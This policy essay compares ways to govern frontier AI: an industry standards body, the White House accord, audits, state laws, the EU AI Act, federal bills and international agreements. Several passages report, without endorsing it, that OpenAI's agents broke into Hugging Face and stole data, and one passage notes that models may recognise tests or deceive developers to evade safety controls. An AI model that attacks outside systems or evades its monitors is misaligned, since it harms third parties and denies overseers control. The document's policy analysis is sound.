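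Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It appears not to have launched as of late November.

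According to Stan, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Each task would fill a gap. For example, developers haven't agreed on a minimum period for outside testing. Under a common definition of an incident, OpenAI might have had to report what its agents were doing in May, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. But the reports don't specify what the authority could do to a company that ignored its standards.

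### How FINRA enforces its rules

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs, which include writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation, and licensing people who sell securities. Its power comes from a law that requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A rule reaches a firm in several stages:

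1. FINRA drafts the rule and sends it to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect.
2. FINRA's examiners inspect every member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often.
3. If they suspect a breach, they can demand records and testimony. FINRA can bar a person from the industry simply for refusing.
4. A hearing panel decides contested cases. It can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion.
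5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Expulsion from an industry body is a severe penalty when firms generally can't do business with the public without being members. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body could still release its next model.

FINRA's critics think it doesn't use its powers enough. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted" but didn't label any in the first year, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved it.

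Fines would have to be much larger in AI to deter developers. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by breaking the rules and releasing a model a month early, with a 25% chance of being caught. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $4 billion. FINRA's largest penalty as of 2021 was about $70 million, against the broker Robinhood. For a company that can afford such sums, losing permission to release a model would be a more credible threat than a fine.

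An agency other than the SEC could oversee an AI regulator. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but Congress has given other agencies comparable roles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, supervises a private body that writes mandatory reliability rules for the electricity grid. In both securities and electricity, though, Congress had to pass a law before a private body's rules could bind companies that didn't want to join.

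### The nuclear industry's inspectors

A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in March 1979, and by the end of that year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No law requires membership, but every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches the operators at work and compares them with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant and shows the chief executives how their plants compare with the others. It keeps the grades from the public so that staff will speak frankly. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of their peers, and it can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

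INPO can be effective partly because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a reactor. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so severely that its top executives left the following year. INPO had no power to dismiss them, but the owner needed to convince the NRC that the plant was safe to reopen.

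Operators also had a strong reason to watch each other, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies have started to share this kind of risk. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, but it contributed to demands for rules on every developer. But electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by revealing their methods to each other, whereas an inspection team from Google would learn a lot of commercially valuable information at Anthropic.

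| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for firms that trade for the public | Voluntary, but universal | Voluntary, with three companies so far |
| Rules | Written by FINRA, mostly approved by the SEC | INPO's own performance standards | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and people from other plants | Probably by certified auditors |
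| Penalty | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Bad grades, pressure from peers, higher insurance costs | None stated |
| Government backing | The SEC can overrule it | The NRC can close a reactor | None |

The plan for AI therefore includes writing rules and perhaps inspection, but no way to make a reluctant company cooperate. Hassabis's July proposal would eventually have provided one by barring a developer that failed the tests from deploying its model in the American market. But that rule would have been hard to apply to open weights, which Americans can download from a foreign website.

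Losing federal oversight also leaves the companies more exposed to antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting two Texas brokers off from its members without a hearing. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had direct power to supervise those commissions. An AI authority with no government supervisor would have a weaker defense if it punished a member or told companies to delay their models. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

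### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and the danger of a model breaking into other systems.
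2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer improves on the Seoul commitments, which left checks during training largely to the developer. This kind of monitoring could have caught OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face.

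The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that "over time" it might make sense to put the four steps into law. For now the accord is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. He has since created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Neither task includes checking whether the six companies have kept their commitments.

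Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The newsletter AI Central dismissed it in *Incumbent Advantage*, arguing that every signatory already has all four layers. That claim is hard to accept in OpenAI's case, because the company had left the Hugging Face tests without the monitoring it used on its products. A company may well have a safety team, an outside evaluator and a board committee without any of them covering the activity that goes wrong.

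### Whether the government could punish a broken promise

A company can sometimes get into legal trouble for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when nobody had, the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

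The accord's vaguer promises would be much harder to enforce. A company could argue about whether its controls were "robust", and because the accord has no deadlines, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. A company that openly abandoned the accord might not be deceiving anyone.

The penalties also tend to come late. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. Instead it obtains an order forbidding further deception and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in seven years.

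The FTC has nevertheless begun to investigate AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. AI Central adds that the FTC plans to question METR, which evaluated several of the recent incidents. The investigation could therefore show whether public statements about safety matched what the companies and their evaluators knew.

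### How an outside audit would run

Auditors need a specific claim to check. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every training run in which a model can use tools, and that somebody reviews each serious alert within an hour. An audit of this claim might go as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on what the audit covers. It includes internal tests as well as products.
2. They settle what would count as a failure before anyone looks at the results.
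3. The auditor gets a list of all the relevant runs from the company's computing records and chooses a sample. If the company chose the sample, it could leave out the runs it had forgotten to monitor.
4. The auditor reads the logs, interviews staff, and stages harmless break-in attempts to see whether the monitors notice.
5. The company reads a draft and corrects factual mistakes, but can't change the conclusions.
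6. The auditor reports to the board's committee and, ideally, publishes a summary.
7. The auditor comes back later to see whether the company has fixed the problems.

Even if the monitors caught all 50 staged attempts, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 6% of such attempts. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss. Both calculations assume that the staged attempts resemble real ones, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test or invent a method that the auditor hasn't thought of.

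### Where an audit can fail

An auditor can assess only what the company shows them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy researchers, points out that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. For example, OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, so the review did not cover the warnings the company had missed. An auditor under such limits can write an accurate report that still misleads readers.

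The company usually chooses and pays the auditor too. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. Letting the company choose can be harmful even if every auditor is honest, because the most lenient auditor decides the outcome, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Suppose that a developer's controls are inadequate and that each auditor has a 30% chance of wrongly passing them. If the company can consult several auditors and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is about 66% with three auditors and 83% with five.

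Changing who pays auditors can help make audits much more accurate. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The results may not fully apply to frontier models, because few people can recheck a model's safety test, while anyone with the right instrument can recheck a chimney. Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified auditors.

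The accord's signatories still haven't agreed on an audit standard, so two companies could each pass their own audit but fail the other's. Financial auditors, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. The National Law Review notes that the signatories haven't settled what their auditors must test, what qualifications they need, how independent they must be or whether anyone will publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

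Auditors have their own reason to want rules. A technology auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Without a standard, a company that only wants a certificate will choose a quick, cheap audit.

The Council on Foreign Relations would have AI companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This is better than the plan for the Standards Authority, because there the same three companies would fund the body, help write its standards, and pay the auditors it certified. But neutral funders would have to pay enough to attract experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

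### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, work inside a developer for months and see much of what its own safety staff see. They have time to follow up surprising results and can watch the model during training, when an ordinary auditor might not know it exists.

Nuclear regulation has long used a version of this idea. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant, where they can walk into the control room unannounced. It reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The inspectors work for the government, and a plant that dislikes a report can't end their access.

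METR's evaluators have less protection. Anthropic can redact some of what they publish and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Like GPT-2's early testers, evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may avoid some disputes with it. A public record of every redaction and the reason for it would at least let readers judge how much the company was withholding. California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that state proposals published in November include independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

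### Audit laws in California and Illinois

States have started to set some of the rules that the White House accord lacks. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that California had enacted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. AB 1405, one of two bills on the subject, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment would give auditors something to lose, as a licence does for accountants.

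SB 813 was more ambitious when its sponsor introduced it in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Such a defence gives companies a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient certifier. The attorney general would therefore have to supervise the certifiers closely and withdraw approval from any that certified unsafe companies.

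Illinois's SB 315 legally requires companies to undergo safety audits. The two states' approaches complement each other, because an audit requirement achieves little if anyone can claim to be an auditor, and companies can ignore a list of approved auditors unless they are required to use it.

### Whether the leading companies are writing rules for their rivals

The main political objection to all these bodies is that big companies may use safety rules to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned about companies using safety rules as a "moat". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that request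 regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law.

AI Central argues that if Congress turns the accord's four layers into law, the signatories will have designed rules that suit their existing staff and procedures, while smaller companies will have to build theirs from scratch. The burden could be uneven. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 10%.

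Hassabis's proposal would avoid much of this by exempting models below the frontier. But the exemption depends on a model's abilities, so a small company with a very capable model would still have to comply. Hassabis also wants laboratories to help fix critical weaknesses discovered after release, which open-weight developers can't guarantee for downloaded copies. Such a rule could effectively ban open frontier models.

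The companies' best reply is that they know things nobody else does, because they run the largest models, see attempts to misuse them, and employ many of the people who can test them properly. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that expertise has become concentrated in private companies. For much the same reason, early biosafety rules came from the scientists who did the experiments. Critics can have interests too. Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he accuses, and it came last in SaferAI's review of safety frameworks.

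The accord is weak evidence of a plot against competitors, since it imposes nothing on companies that didn't sign. AI Central also concedes that the accord's demands don't go as far as those the signatories had made publicly. The objection is stronger where leading companies help shape rules that others can't see. In August, Nolan (2026) reported on smaller developers' complaints about a federal rulebook that the government kept private, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

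The companies' expertise justifies consulting them but not giving them control. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) wants independent standard-setting and auditing on top of companies' internal systems, without a regulator that the White House controls. The Standards Authority could move in this direction by publishing its draft rules for comment and giving open-weight developers seats on its board. It could also require any member that proposes a rule to estimate what compliance would cost a company one-hundredth the member's size.

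## Norms set by governments and international agreements

Unlike a voluntary standards body, a legislature can make a reluctant company cooperate. For frontier models, lawmakers have tried disclosure laws, which make a developer publish its own safety rules and follow them, and safety duties, which make a developer keep the danger low enough to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator or a court. Suppose a developer's published rules let it release a model that it thinks has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe. The release would comply with a disclosure law, but a regulator enforcing a safety duty could decide that 5% was too much. Most laws on frontier models are disclosure laws, and the main exception is the European Union's.

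### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for foundation models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", test the model by up-to-date methods, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This is a safety duty, because a company that follows its own policy can still break the law by mitigating too little. But the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

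The Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to both.

Under that chapter, a developer has to do several things before release:

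1. It writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
3. It tests the model and estimates each risk, normally with help from independent evaluators.
4. It compares the risks with the criteria in its framework, and goes ahead only if they "are determined to be acceptable".
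5. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the decision.

In the fourth step, the developer applies its own criteria. The Code therefore works much like a disclosure law, although it sets out a safety duty. Martino Lena points out that developers have to justify their criteria but also largely decide what counts as an adequate justification. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make value judgements, such as how to score a refusal, so that the office can compare their answers. She thinks the technology changes too quickly for fixed safety standards to be realistic, but the comparison would at least reveal a developer that was much laxer than the others.

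Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, however, so it would usually act after release, when it would be too late to recall any weights that people had already downloaded. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which could let the Commission learn of a problem earlier.

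### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

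SB 53, a California disclosure law, places its heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and requires them only to describe whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

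Developers also have several reporting duties, which the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out:

- Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a developer publishes a report on it. Large developers include the results of their risk assessments and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, the role of any outside evaluators.
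- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or disclose them within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of the year's revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than a single fine.

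A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes silent changes harder but doesn't stop a company from weakening its rules. The framework it publishes for California need not contain all its promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it doesn't violate the duty to follow the framework.

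### The first year of SB 53

The law's first serious test was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't have to report. OpenAI's agents had stolen data, but the law counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

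Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, said at a hearing in August that none of the frontier companies had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. Thresholds that high keep trivial reports away from a small office, but they also leave the state with little information about near misses, which might have warned it of something worse.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, explains why the state chose disclosure. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose lead writers included Rishi Bommasani,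 one of the Stanford researchers who had found in 2021 that norms were missing.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The Hugging Face attack supports their point about incidents. California has relied more on trust than on verification, though it has since passed laws on auditors.

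The study also illustrates that governments and companies draw on the same small group of experts. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, but a regulator that relies on this group will often consult people who have worked, or will soon work, for the companies it oversees.

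### New York and the safety duties that states dropped

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this prohibition with a duty, worded much like California's, to publish and follow a framework.

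New York adopted California's thresholds too, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers have to tell it who owns them in a filed statement.

California had also considered a safety duty in SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that it would create new liability for harm caused by AI, require developers to be able to shut their models down, and make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

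AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the states were right to start with required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into law, but a weaker one against a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which doesn't go out of date when models improve. Under a general duty, though, nobody knows in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. Disclosure may eventually help with this, because once most developers publish what they do, a court can compare a careless company with its peers.

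### Federal bills

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI supported licensing the most powerful models in 2023, but the federal government has since opposed states' attempts to regulate them. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. It is mainly a disclosure bill. Developers would publish reports on their models and tell the government about critical incidents, and the government would license independent organisations to verify what the largest developers do. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could therefore cost $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

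Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover models that a company is still testing. But the secretary would have to know about the danger, and even OpenAI didn't realise for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

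The most contested question is whether the federal law should override state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan's party won majorities in both houses in November. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

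Senators have discussed a stronger draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Other members of Congress have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, or letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

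| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Safety duty in the Act, developers' own criteria in the Code | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure, with a safety duty for emergencies |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Not compared here |
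| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who could stop a model | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce |

### Testing by government institutes

CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes that tested GLM-5.2, also test closed models before release. A developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with its safeguards turned down. The institute runs its own tests, for example on hacking or biology, and tells the developer the results. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

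These tests can improve a product. In 2025, CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But neither institute can stop a release. Both rely on agreements with developers, since no law requires a company to submit a model. Anthropic could therefore release Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access.

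In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). CBS News reported that companies don't have to publish the results or reveal whether they took part. Sam Altman has confirmed that OpenAI submitted Astra. When a company stays silent, its competitors can't tell whether it submitted its model, so the scheme does little to build a shared expectation that companies will take part.

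The US government can still stop a model by other means, as it did with Fable. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Anthropic disputed that the government's security concern justified this. The case shows that an administration can act within days.

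A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would give CAISI a clearer role. LawAI describes this role as "quasi-regulatory", since CAISI would administer the rules on disclosure and independent verification. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current appropriation of $15 million, according to Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office, the draft includes a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A precise definition would begin to settle how much mitigation is enough, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

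### Formal technical standards

Laws often leave technical detail to standards. Committees of experts write these standards, and companies anywhere can adopt them. *SB 53*, for example, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Existing standards can help developers organise their work, but are much less help in deciding whether to release a frontier model.

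The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks and how they correct mistakes. An auditor can certify a company against the standard. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process, but staff could follow that process and still approve a dangerous model.

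The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its draft guidelines on the misuse of foundation models, revised in January 2025, come closer to a release rule. They advise each developer to set its own limit on the risk of misuse and to manage that risk before releasing a model.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the AI Act. It has concentrated on high-risk uses, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, and it missed its original deadline of April 2025. If it later writes a standard for models with systemic risk and the Commission accepts it, developers who follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. The committee could then set limits that the Code leaves to each developer. The companies' influence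 on the committee would then matter more, because much of the relevant expertise comes from their staff.

### The Paris call

No national law covers every leading developer, so some governments have tried to agree on common practices. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including SaferAI.

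The most detailed account of their promises is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026):

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering both malicious use and loss of control. They will build on the work of an international network of government institutes.
- The signatories will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
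- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and make sure they can shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The repository could be the most useful part because, if every developer reported the same tests in the same format, outsiders could compare models directly and easily spot missing results. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories also didn't agree on a level of risk that would rule out a release. On this point the Paris call is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which required each company to set its own thresholds.

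The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit reported. Neither did xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to put AI on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The call remains open, so more countries may join.

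### The United Nations and the US-China dialogue

The United Nations includes nearly every country but has concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel summarises research and can't set rules, but it could still help governments without their own testing institutes judge companies' claims.

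The United States and China matter more for frontier models because their companies build nearly all of them. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The incident channel is useful even if the two countries never agree on how to release models. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation could keep the other government from treating an accident as a deliberate attack.

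### Legitimacy, speed and borders

The strongest argument for leaving release rules to governments is that the public bears the risk and can vote governments out. In June, Altman told G7 leaders that people and democratic institutions should shape the technology's future, "not just" the companies that build it. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined model safety with local disputes about data centres, so the result is only weak evidence of support for a release rule. But a government loses some legitimacy when it keeps its rules secret, as the US administration has done with its testing framework.

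Governments are often slow to regulate AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and got its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Open models can catch up with closed ones in less than a year. Agencies that already have legal powers can respond faster. The European Central Bank, for example, gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to explain how they would defend against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Such measures help protect potential victims but don't affect which models developers release.

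American states have regulated AI faster than Congress, but their rules may be inconsistent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate on this in December. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, argued that different rules in each state would be especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to a proposal to restrict state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's objection is weaker for frontier models so far, because New York largely copied California's rules and the heaviest duties in both states apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

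Strict national rules can deprive a country's residents of useful models while giving them limited protection. GovAI notes, in introducing a June 2026 study by Lidiard and colleagues, that developers have sometimes delayed or withheld new models in the EU and the UK. A criminal abroad can still use a model that isn't on sale in Europe to attack a European hospital.
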